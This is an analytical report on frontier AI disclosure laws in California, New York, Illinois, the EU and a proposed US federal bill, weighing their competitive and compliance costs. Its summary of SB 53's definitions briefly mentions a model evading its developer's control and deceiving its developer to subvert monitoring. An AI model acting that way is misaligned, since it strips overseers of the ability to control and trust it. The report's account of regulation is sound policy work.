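# The competitive cost of transparency and disclosure mandates on frontier AI developers

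## What the disclosure laws require and who sees the information

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks, describe each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to a government office. California and the European Union have such laws in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Critics argue that these requirements make developers lose ground to foreign rivals, especially Chinese ones, while supporters either think the effect is trivial or welcome a restraint on a race they consider harmful.

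Anyone, including a rival, can read a safety document on a company's website. A confidential filing, which a company gives to a regulator but not to the public, reaches a rival only if someone mishandles or steals it. Worries about leakage (a rival learning something technically or commercially useful from a mandated disclosure) therefore apply mainly to public documents, and the laws differ considerably in what they make public.

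All of these laws apply based on the computing power used to train a model, roughly measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The American laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which only well-funded developers can reach.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state statute specifically about frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*.

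SB 53 defines two classes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

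Nearly everything in SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, copyright or job losses, and the law does not require risk assessments for them.

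A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numerical parameters that are in effect the model itself). The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it chooses the substance and the level of technical detail. Breaking its own framework is still a violation. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

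A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies were already publishing such documents, called "system cards" or "model cards", and a system card that contains the required information satisfies the law. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as deployment, so it does not require a report.

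Companies also use their strongest models internally, sometimes well before release, and the public does not see the risks of that use. A large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. It does so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The agency must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

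Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same agency within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The initial report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

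SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the term suggests. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a rival's hackers stole a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would ordinarily have nothing to report under the law. This is odd from a safety standpoint, but it spares the developer a disclosure it would probably find painful.

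Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. (A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.) The company decides what to remove and doesn't need an official's prior approval. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, but need not send it to the state.

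SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a policy or contract to stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and may not retaliate if they do. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

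Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller developers must produce a basic transparency report and incident reports, but face no fine under that clause if they don't.

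### New York and Illinois

New York brought its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law before the act became final. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the initial legislation on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

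The New York and California laws differ in how quickly a developer must report incidents. New York allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, a difference the law firm Wiley stresses in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting triggers listed in IRMI's reference entry on the Act, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, closely match California's, including the requirement that loss of control cause death or injury. A company will therefore report much the same events to New York as to California, but sooner and with less information about them.

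The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. That office can write rules to implement the Act, so New York's requirements could grow more detailed without a new statute. California's emergency agency can write rules on little beyond which federal reporting rules may substitute for the state's own. Under the agreement that Hochul announced in December 2025, penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

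Illinois came third, with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Its main addition is a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The official summary lists rules on the auditor's access to the developer and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An audit lets more people see a company's internal records, even when the published result is short.

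Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Large developers must also send that agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes a separate penalty for repeat violations. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028.

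Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard or several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The three states require nearly the same public documents but differ on incident-reporting deadlines, recipients and audits, and those differences add compliance costs.

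### The European Union's code of practice

The European duties come from the AI Act, a regulation that binds any company placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined, while most other large American developers signed all or part of it. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the same articles of the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

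The code's transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while its safety and security chapter concerns only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk once training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so some models not covered by SB 53 still fall under the strictest European duties.

Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form covering such things as the model's architecture, size and training data, and the computing and energy used to train it. The form is far more technical than anything in SB 53, but signatories do not have to publish it. The code only encourages them to consider publishing some of the contents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can obtain the form on request, and national authorities can do so through the AI Office.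 Firms that build products on the model receive a smaller set of information and should get any additional information they need within 14 days of asking.

The copyright chapter requires signatories to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, respect machine-readable signals from website owners refusing the use of their content, and name a contact for complaints. It encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy. The AI Act itself requires every provider to publish a summary of the content it used for training. California's training-data law, AB 2013, has a roughly similar requirement.

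The safety and security chapter covers similar subjects to SB 53, but its documents go first to the regulator rather than the public. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It also writes a Model Report for each model, covering the risk assessment, test results, mitigations and reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have this report by the time the model reaches the market, although a signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Signatories publish a summarised version of either document only if, and insofar as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

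The code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A theft of model weights that injures nobody, which SB 53 does not require companies to report, must be reported to the AI Office within five days.

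Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

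### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not yet enacted a frontier disclosure law. The closest bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Much of its language comes from SB 53, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but it classifies companies by spending as well as revenue. A large developer would be one that, with its affiliates, earned more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer would be one that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. The lower revenue threshold would cover a well-funded lab with low revenue that counts as a small company under SB 53.

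The federal bill keeps SB 53's framework, transparency report and quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. A company that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could postpone the public report until a more open release if it first sent the report to the Commerce Department. Developers could also redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms". In exchange, they would have to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whereas under SB 53 that copy stays in the company's own files. The public would thus see no more than it does under California's law, but the Commerce Department would collect the passages that companies consider too sensitive to publish.

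The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives also drops the injury requirement for incidents, so unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control over a model would count even if no one was hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred, and alert law enforcement to an imminent danger to life within 24 hours. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The maximum penalty would again be $1 million per violation, but each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a company that withheld a report for 30 days could owe $30 million.

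Large developers would have to commission a yearly independent audit and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the result. They could not lawfully develop or operate a frontier model without also filing an annual statement of their owners and contacts. The bill goes well beyond disclosure for very large developers, which would need a federally licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

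As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets of this preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The clause has since become the main point of dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan released an outline on 19 November 2026 under which stricter state laws would survive, but that the full text had not appeared by 29 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan may proceed without him. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their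 successors.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. At the start of December the bill was still a proposal. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. By then it may also compete with a testing, audit and disclosure bill that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

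### Public documents and confidential filings

The table sets out the main duties by recipient. The EU rows follow the code; the fines attach to the AI Act.

| Law | Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
| | Transparency report | Public | Before or at deployment | Same |
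| | Summary of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services, confidential | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same |
| | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services, confidential; police or similar authority if life is at risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Same |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Framework and transparency report | Public | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
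| | Incident report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Framework | Public | From 1 January 2028 | Civil penalty, with a separate one for repeat violations |
| | Independent audit | Auditor; results subject to publication rules | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | Same |
| | Incident report | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Same |
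| EU AI Act and code | Technical documentation | AI Office on request; a smaller set to downstream firms | 14 days for downstream requests | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| | Framework and Model Report | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Five business days after confirmation; by market release | Same |
| | Summary of training content | Public | At market release | Same |
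| | Incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework and transparency report | Public; unredacted copy to Commerce | One year after enactment; before or at deployment | $1 million per violation per day |
| | Independent audit | Public summary and redacted report | Yearly; publication within 30 days of receipt | Same |
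| | Incident report | Commerce, confidential; state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Same |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a description of its safety procedures and summaries of its risk assessments. It does not require the developer to publish the model's architecture, parameter count, training methods or code. The documents do imply that training took more than 10^26 FLOP, but competitors can usually guess that. Any other sensitive information that competitors learn from these documents must come from the risk material, such as test results that show what a model can do.

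European regulators can request much more of the information a rival would want, but the AI Act requires them to keep it confidential. Information is less protected when it goes to downstream firms. The Act's list of what those firms should receive includes a model's architecture and number of parameters, subject to trade secret protection, and a company that buys access to a model may well be building a competing one. Whether these disclosures help competitors will depend on how much providers can withhold as trade secrets.

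California exempts incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, internal-use summaries and protected employee reports from its public-records law. The exemption for incident reports does not mention the 24-hour warnings that go to police or other agencies, so those warnings would have to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for investigative records. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets when they do so, but the statute does not forbid the transfer.

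From 1 January 2027, the emergency agency must also produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with trade secrets removed. Because so few companies train models at this scale, an informed competitor might still be able to work out which one had an incident.

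## What counts as a competitive cost, and the argument that disclosure causes one

The argument that disclosure laws cost American developers ground against foreign rivals combines four premises:

1. The mandate makes a developer do or reveal something that it otherwise would not.
2. This slows the developer's progress or helps a rival.
3. The foreign rival does not bear the same duty.
4. The loss is large enough to matter to the lead, meaning the number of months by which one developer or country reaches a given level of capability before another.

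The argument works only if all of these conditions hold. If a developer would have published the same document anyway, the law has changed nothing. If the document is new but takes little time to write and teaches rivals nothing, the developer doesn't fall behind. If the foreign rival has to do the same work, both slow down and the gap between them stays roughly the same. And a two-day delay may not matter to a developer that is several months ahead.

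Modest doubts about each premise therefore add up quickly. Someone who thinks each premise is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should think the whole argument only about 24 percent likely (0.7⁴). The real probabilities will vary from duty to duty, so the argument could fail for California's transparency reports and still succeed for the technical details that providers must give downstream firms under European law.

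### Incremental, relative and national cost

The gross cost of a mandate is everything a developer spends or reveals to comply with it. The incremental cost is only the part the developer would have avoided without the mandate. If a developer spends ten staff-months on a system card under the mandate and would have spent eight anyway, the gross cost is ten staff-months and the incremental cost is two.

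A cost can also be absolute or relative. The absolute cost is what the developer loses, and the relative cost is that loss minus what the rival loses to the same duty. If both developers spend two extra staff-months, the relative cost is zero. A competitive cost has to be both incremental and relative.

If every serious developer in the world had to spend two weeks on a risk report before each release, every model would arrive two weeks later, but no developer would gain on another. Equal duties can still create a competitive cost if the reports leak useful information. When a leader and a laggard both publish, the laggard probably learns more, because the leader has more worth copying.

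If a US company has to publish an embarrassing test result and loses a large customer to another US company, the first company suffers a competitive cost, but the country mostly doesn't, because the revenue and the work stay at home. The same is true of technical progress, because a country's lead depends on whichever of its developers is furthest ahead. Suppose the best US developer is eight months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the second-best US developer is seven months ahead. A duty that delayed only the front-runner by two months would cut that company's lead to six months, but the national lead would fall only to seven. Close competition at home protects the country when one company is delayed, but not when a duty slows every US developer at once.

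Finally, a company that already publishes everything the law requires may have a large gross cost, but its incremental cost is little more than some legal review and the risk of a fine for mistakes. It also loses the freedom to stop publishing, which has value if it expects to become more secretive as its models improve. The right baseline is therefore what the company would have published in future without the law, which may be less than it published last year.

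### The critics' case

On 11 December 2025, President Trump made the race argument official in an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

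His specific, narrower complaints were that fifty different state regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. He singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which is not a frontier disclosure law. The complaint about start-ups also has little force against SB 53, because its heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

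The complaint about a patchwork is more serious, but it concerns the extra cost of a second and third law on the same subject. A single national disclosure standard would address it. The CCIA, a technology trade association, has argued for one national rulebook, and Trump's order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. That constitutional objection would apply even if disclosure did developers no harm. Trump did not compare American legal duties with Chinese ones or estimate how much time American developers would lose.

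Meta made a different case when it refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and goes far beyond the AI Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported that Meta had previously complained that the Commission's work on general-purpose AI stifles innovation. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Kaplan also warned the code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies. Some of those companies shared his worry, and Mistral and others had asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, but the Commission declined.

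Kaplan's warning is mainly about Europe falling behind, which would be Europe's loss more than Meta's. It also doesn't separate the code's gross cost to Meta from its incremental cost. Meta has to comply with the AI Act whether or not it signs the code, so the incremental cost is only what the code adds to the Act. Legal uncertainty could be a real part of that. But Meta's American rivals face the same Act, and OpenAI said it would sign because it regarded the code as a workable way to meet the rules and expand in Europe. OpenAI, at least, had a commercial benefit to weigh against the cost.

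### The supporters' case

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, mostly denied the first premise. In July 2025 he announced amendments that turned the bill into a transparency law for the largest developers. His statement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". On this view, responsible companies already do most of what the law asks, and the law stops less responsible ones from undercutting them. Wiener also stressed that companies could redact what they publish to protect intellectual property.

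Applying the same disclosure rules to all American companies doesn't protect them from a Chinese competitor that the rules don't cover. But a developer might still support a mandate out of self-interest. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the Legislature passed it, which is some evidence that a frontier developer thought the competitive cost bearable. It is weaker evidence that the cost is low for every developer, since a company that already publishes a lot gains on its domestic rivals when the law makes them publish more.

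The amendments drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and more demanding bill. In the report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know about their models and outsiders get the means to check it, though they endorsed no particular legislation. They argued that publishing verified safety practices would create a "race to the top" because everyone could see which companies cut corners. They also pointed out that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so sharing it should cost considerably less than producing it from scratch.

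In a follow-up report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Some supporters have since joined the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the original report and helped write the follow-up, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the follow-up, is at OpenAI.

### What developers published before the laws

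Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers made the voluntary commitments Wiener had in mind at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to test their models for severe risks and adopt safety protocols. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the commitments called for public transparency and for sharing more detail with trusted parties such as the developers' home governments. SB 53 has much the same structure, with public frameworks and confidential filings.

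The best measure of what companies published is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test and distribute their main model. This was either the model the company chose or the one the researchers considered its flagship, as of about May 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the index is a useful baseline for it.

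The table matches some of SB 53's requirements to the closest questions in the index. The match is loose because the index covers all kinds of risk and SB 53 covers only catastrophic ones.

| SB 53 requirement | Closest question in the index | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions | Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
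| Capability thresholds | Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Role of outside evaluators | Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Summary of risk assessments and results | Risk evaluation done before release and published with it | 4 |

The first premise is false for some duties and true for others. Publishing a model's permitted uses puts no extra burden on any company. Far fewer companies published risk results at release. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did, while Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not meet the index's standard. AI21 is probably too small for SB 53 to cover, since it reported using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for an earlier model, less than a hundredth of the law's threshold.

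Anthropic and OpenAI already bore much of the cost of SB 53. The incremental cost is larger for Google and Meta, though part of it may be publishing on time. xAI had the most left to do, since it scored zero on every question about risks and mitigations.

Voluntary promises were a poor guide to what companies would publish. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights, but Wan and colleagues recount that by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. The higher figure in the table partly reflects new disclosures that companies made for the index.

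### Whether voluntary disclosure was falling

The average score in the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. If these scores are taken at face value, transparency fell sharply in 2025, which would mean that the laws force companies to reveal much more than they otherwise would.

The headline exaggerates the fall. The researchers replaced more than half the questions, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They added companies that disclose little, such as xAI and Alibaba. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but this time the researchers had to compile six themselves, and those scored about half as well as the ones companies submitted.

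Comparing the same companies across both years removes one of these problems. Of the nine companies scored both times, seven had lower scores in the second year. Wan and colleagues give enough detail to calculate the change for eight of the nine, whose scores fell by about 6 points on average, much less than the headline 17. That average includes large gains by IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses. Scores for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which matter more for frontier regulation, fell by about 11 points on average. Most of that drop came from Meta, down 29, and OpenAI, down 14. Even these comparisons rely on a different set of questions each year.

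Some changes are clear regardless of the scoring. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and it dropped an earlier description of the behaviours its models should avoid. Overall, I think — 

with some hesitation, given the changed questions — that voluntary disclosure by the largest developers did fall in 2025, though by much less than the headline suggests.

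Much of the information companies stopped disclosing concerned computing and training data, which SB 53 does not cover. On the subjects closest to SB 53, the average score for risks fell from 47 percent in the 2024 index to 32 percent in 2025, while the score for mitigations rose from 31 to 37 percent. The decline in disclosure is therefore better evidence of the incremental cost of the European duties, which do cover computing and training data, than of the cost of the American ones.

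Voluntary efforts also appear to have weakened since. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. A company that voluntarily drops a safety commitment could presumably drop disclosure too, although the two are not the same.

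If companies voluntarily disclose less over time, the incremental cost of a mandate grows because the law requires more than they would otherwise do. Supporters have to concede this if they argue both that the law merely codifies existing practice and that companies are backsliding. Critics who cite the growing cost have to accept that the public would otherwise be losing information, which is the main reason for having a mandate.

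### Whether disclosure can increase without a trade-off

Bommasani and colleagues argue that this conflict is smaller than it looks. They write that companies and the industry as a whole are not "at the Pareto frontier", where gaining more of one good means giving up some of another. Because AI disclosure norms are immature, they say, companies could reveal more with little or no harm to security, innovation or trade secrets.

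They attach conditions to this claim. Companies can safely publish what their competitors already know, and general facts about risks that other models have already shown. Companies can also give commercially sensitive information to a government, as long as the government keeps it secure. The claim is close to true by definition for knowledge that rivals already have, and more informative but less certain for everything else.

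In the index, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and companies differed widely on nearly every subject, which suggests that habit and priorities explain much of the silence. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five of the training data summaries that the EU requires and found that four passed, including some by small open-source teams. As of March 2026, they had found none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. If small teams can write these summaries, the work can't be much of an obstacle for a company with billions in revenue.

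But neither IBM nor an open-source project has much to lose by being open. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and it advertises trustworthiness to business customers. The developers thought to use the most computing power are also the most secretive about it, as one would expect if those secrets were valuable. Google told the index's researchers that computing figures, combined with other details, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". Anthropic declined to answer 27 of the 100 questions "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Companies have an obvious interest in making these claims, but the claims may still be true.

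Anthropic and OpenAI make a better comparison, since both are at the frontier and sell similar products. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more, scoring 46 to OpenAI's 35, and it remained one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. This is only one pair of companies, and Anthropic might have grown faster if it had disclosed less, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI could have answered several more questions without serious harm. Most of Anthropic's additional answers covered topics such as how people use its models and how it enforces its usage rules, which would not help a rival train a better model.

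Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California Report, helps to lead the Transparency Index and helped write the EU code, so the three are not independent of one another. The claim about the Pareto frontier is the judgement of people who favour more transparency and did not measure what any disclosure cost a company. It is most convincing for descriptions of safety procedures, which many developers already publish, and least convincing for detailed test results that a rival could not otherwise obtain.

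## What compliance costs in hours and money

Frontier developers do not appear to have published what they spend on complying with disclosure laws. The available figures are forecasts, mostly for drafts rather than final laws, and they come from a federal agency, a critic of AI regulation and an organisation that wanted more of it. None of them is reliable on its own, but even the highest is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so it matters less which one is right.

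### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule to collect confidential reports on frontier AI. The rule would have covered any company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a very large computing cluster. Companies would have notified the Bureau of their plans every quarter and then had 30 days to answer questions about training, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. The Bureau's Federal Register notice (2024) estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined, without a breakdown or a dollar figure.

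The Bureau's total of 5,000 hours implies an average of at least 333 hours per company, because it expected "between zero and 15 companies" to qualify. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. Commentators usually quote the 333-hour figure, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, mistakenly read as a maximum.

The Chamber still thought the figure too low, and so did two technology trade associations. CCIA (2024) wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, reported that its members found quarterly reporting "considerably more time-intensive". None of the three gave its own estimate. They could probably have obtained one, because the Bureau had sent developers a mandatory survey on similar subjects in January 2024. Anyone who filled it in knew roughly how long it took. All three were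 asking for less frequent reports, which gave them a reason to stress the burden.

The Chamber's explanation is plausible, though. Each report would need lawyers and the people who run the computing hardware, build the models, test them for dangerous behaviour and forecast customer demand. Divided among those five teams, 333 hours a year is not much, since it comes to about 83 hours a quarter, or two weeks of one person's time.

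The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found official estimates of this kind to be both too low and too high. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) covers 200 estimates from four agencies, not including the Commerce Department. One was too low by as much as $270 million, another was too high by more than 12 million hours, and 76 gave no dollar cost. Where agencies had no data, they relied on staff judgement. The Bureau's figure could therefore be badly wrong, but GAO's findings are no reason to assume it is too low.

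The proposed rule also required less than the state laws do, because it did not include a public framework or transparency report. It is therefore a better guide to the cost of SB 53's quarterly summaries than to the cost of SB 53 as a whole.

### Asking language models

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tends to favour lighter regulation, distrusts official estimates. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), he told three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that various rules would take. For the first year of the Commerce rule, he got 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

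He concluded that official projections may be too optimistic. His results for the Commerce rule barely support this, since one answer was below 333 hours and another was only 14 percent above it. The larger gaps in his article, and his estimates of costs in the billions of dollars, are for California's privacy rules, which could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. Those totals don't indicate what a law covering a handful of frontier developers would cost.

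Rinehart also cites an estimate by Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, that complying with the Commerce rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so her estimate was not based on experience training frontier models.

In June 2025, Rinehart used a similar method in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* to estimate the hours needed to comply with New York's RAISE bill, which the legislature was then considering. He estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that (Rinehart, 2025). A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the first year would take the work of about half to one and a half full-time employees.

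Nobody seems to have checked such answers against the hours a real company spent. A chatbot can produce a detailed and plausible breakdown with no data behind it, and the items may not add up to the stated total. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an analysis of the same bill that someone generated with Claude and posted online, gives totals of 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 a year afterwards, but its items sum to only 1,900 to 2,600 and 800 to 1,115. Its upper total of 1,600 hours for later years matches Rinehart's, so it may be one of the answers he used, though nothing on the page confirms this. If it is, his upper figure for later years is about 40 percent higher than the items support.

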